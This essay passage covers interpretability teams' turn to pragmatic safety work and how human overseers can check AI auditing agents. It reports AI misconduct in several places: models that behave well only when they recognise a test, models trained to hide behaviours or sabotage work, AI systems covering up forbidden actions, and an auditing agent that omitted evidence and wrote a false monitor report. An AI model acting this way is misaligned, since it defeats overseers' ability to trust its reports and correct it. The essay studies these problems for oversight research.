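While these audits were under way, two of the leading interpretability teams moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announces a shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work on specific safety problems. The team now wants to measure its progress with proxy tasks, which have a clear result and stand in for the real goal.

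The post gives two kinds of reasons. First, rapid progress in AI had created new problems and opportunities. Second, interpretability had produced useful results from very incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach. The team doesn't rule out that the more ambitious work could succeed with time.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a major reason for this. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how accurately a small number of features could rebuild a model's activations. These scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be before the features were useful. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar text, but this mostly turned out to be false.

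The post's main example of the new approach is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that corresponded to suspecting a test and subtracted it, which raised the rate to about 8%. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this case had influenced him.

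In this audit, researchers found one direction and subtracted it, so the overseer could compare 0% with 8% instead of reading a circuit. That comparison is easy to absorb, but to trust it, the overseer needs some evidence that subtracting the direction reduced the model's suspicion and didn't make it behave badly for another reason.

Anthropic's team also changed its priorities, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). It used to aim mainly at a full understanding of a model's mechanisms but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder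 to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

People's limits play a part in both Google DeepMind's and Lindsey's accounts, although human capacity is not one of Google DeepMind's two headings and Lindsey's first reasons are about the models and the urgency of the work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that researchers easily fool themselves, and this problem of calibration is a large part of its case for proxy tasks. Lindsey says that investigations require "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment", and an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes would not provide that.

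Introducing a podcast interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin says Nanda sees no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking, for technical and practical reasons. If that is right, the original programme would have failed even with better-trained readers, because they would have had no complete and accurate explanation to read.

Some people disagree with the change of direction. One reader replied to the Google DeepMind post that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would change the world. Cammarata thinks the prospects for understanding networks are much better than he once feared. He doesn't expect people to do all the work by hand, though. He proposes studying neurons and circuits directly and running experiments on them "at agentic scale".

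### AI agents as readers

An AI agent can label features, suppress them and record the results for hours without tiring, and it may have no use for a supernode diagram that helps a person. A natural way to divide the work is for agents to read the mechanistic detail and a person to read their report. The person's working memory then limits the size of the report, but not how much of the model the agents can examine.

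Anthropic's *AuditBench* tests whether agents can use the tools. It covers 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours appear in most conversations and others only in particular situations, and all the models have learned not to reveal them when asked directly. The test compares an investigating agent's success rate with different sets of tools to measure how much the tools help.

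Tools that gave direct access to the model's internals could help, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model prompts and examined its answers. Some tools produced good evidence when researchers tested them alone but did not improve the agent's results. An agent has to decide when to use a tool, notice the one useful line in its output and think of a follow-up test, and it can fail at any of these steps. Human auditors face the same steps. For example, a team that mistook a feature related to reward models for a chemistry feature would have gained little from it.

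Models were also much easier to audit when they had learned the planted behaviour from invented documents rather than from examples of it. The 2025 game used documents, so specialists may do worse on other models than the success of three teams out of four suggests.

Anthropic's benchmark compares tools used alone with tools used by an agent, but it doesn't compare agents with people. No published benchmark seems to have given people and agents the same tools and the same models. Researchers could easily do this with existing models by giving a tool to some specialists and some agents, withholding it from others, and calculating the gain separately for people and agents. A tool might raise the specialists' success rate from 40% to 60% and leave the agents' rate at 50%, or it might help only the agents. Until someone runs such a test, a good result with human auditors is weak evidence that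 a tool will help agents, and vice versa. Wrongly assuming that a tool that helps agents will also help people affects oversight more directly, because if agents do best with thousands of unlabelled features, the person who receives their report may have no practical way to check the evidence behind it.

### What the person still has to check

The January audit suggests that an overseer should read some of the original evidence even when the agent's report is reassuring. At three minutes per conversation, an overseer can read 40 in two hours, or about 2% of the 2,100 with one model. If ten of the 2,100 contain sabotage, a random 40 would include at least one only about 17% of the time. The overseer therefore needs the agent's scores for individual conversations to choose what to read. A few conversations with low scores are also worth reading, in case the agent has consistently overlooked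 a kind of fault.

A report that finds nothing deserves only as much trust as the agent's record of finding things. If a fraction $p$ of models have a serious fault, and the agent catches a fraction $c$ of those and never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model has the fault despite a clean report is

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose one model in ten has such a fault. An agent that catches a third of these faults, as the agent alone did in January, reduces the risk of an undetected fault from 10% to about 7%, while one that catches 90% reduces it to about 1%. The two agents' reports might read equally well, so the overseer needs to know the catch rate.

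The overseer can measure how often the agent leaves evidence out by planting known cases in its material and counting how many reach the final report. Checking only whether the agent recognises each case while reading isn't enough, because the January agent usually recognised the evidence and then left it out.

The agent may also be dishonest. In the January test, the clearest bad behaviour Bowman found in a harmless model was a false and misleading report it wrote while acting as a monitor. An agent from the same family as the model it audits may also share that model's blind spots or faults. A second agent from another developer can help, though the two may agree because they made the same mistake. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, and a fluent report could spread that confidence to people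 who never saw the evidence.

The overseer also has to ask whether the agent tested the model in the right situations. The saboteurs behaved normally on most work unrelated to Anthropic, so an audit built from ordinary customer requests could have missed them. Treutlein and colleagues trained the saboteurs on records of Anthropic's real internal work, and the auditing agent produced similar tasks. An overseer elsewhere would need to know enough about how people will use a model to notice when the tests leave out a whole kind of task, and no amount of detail about the model's activations would supply that knowledge.
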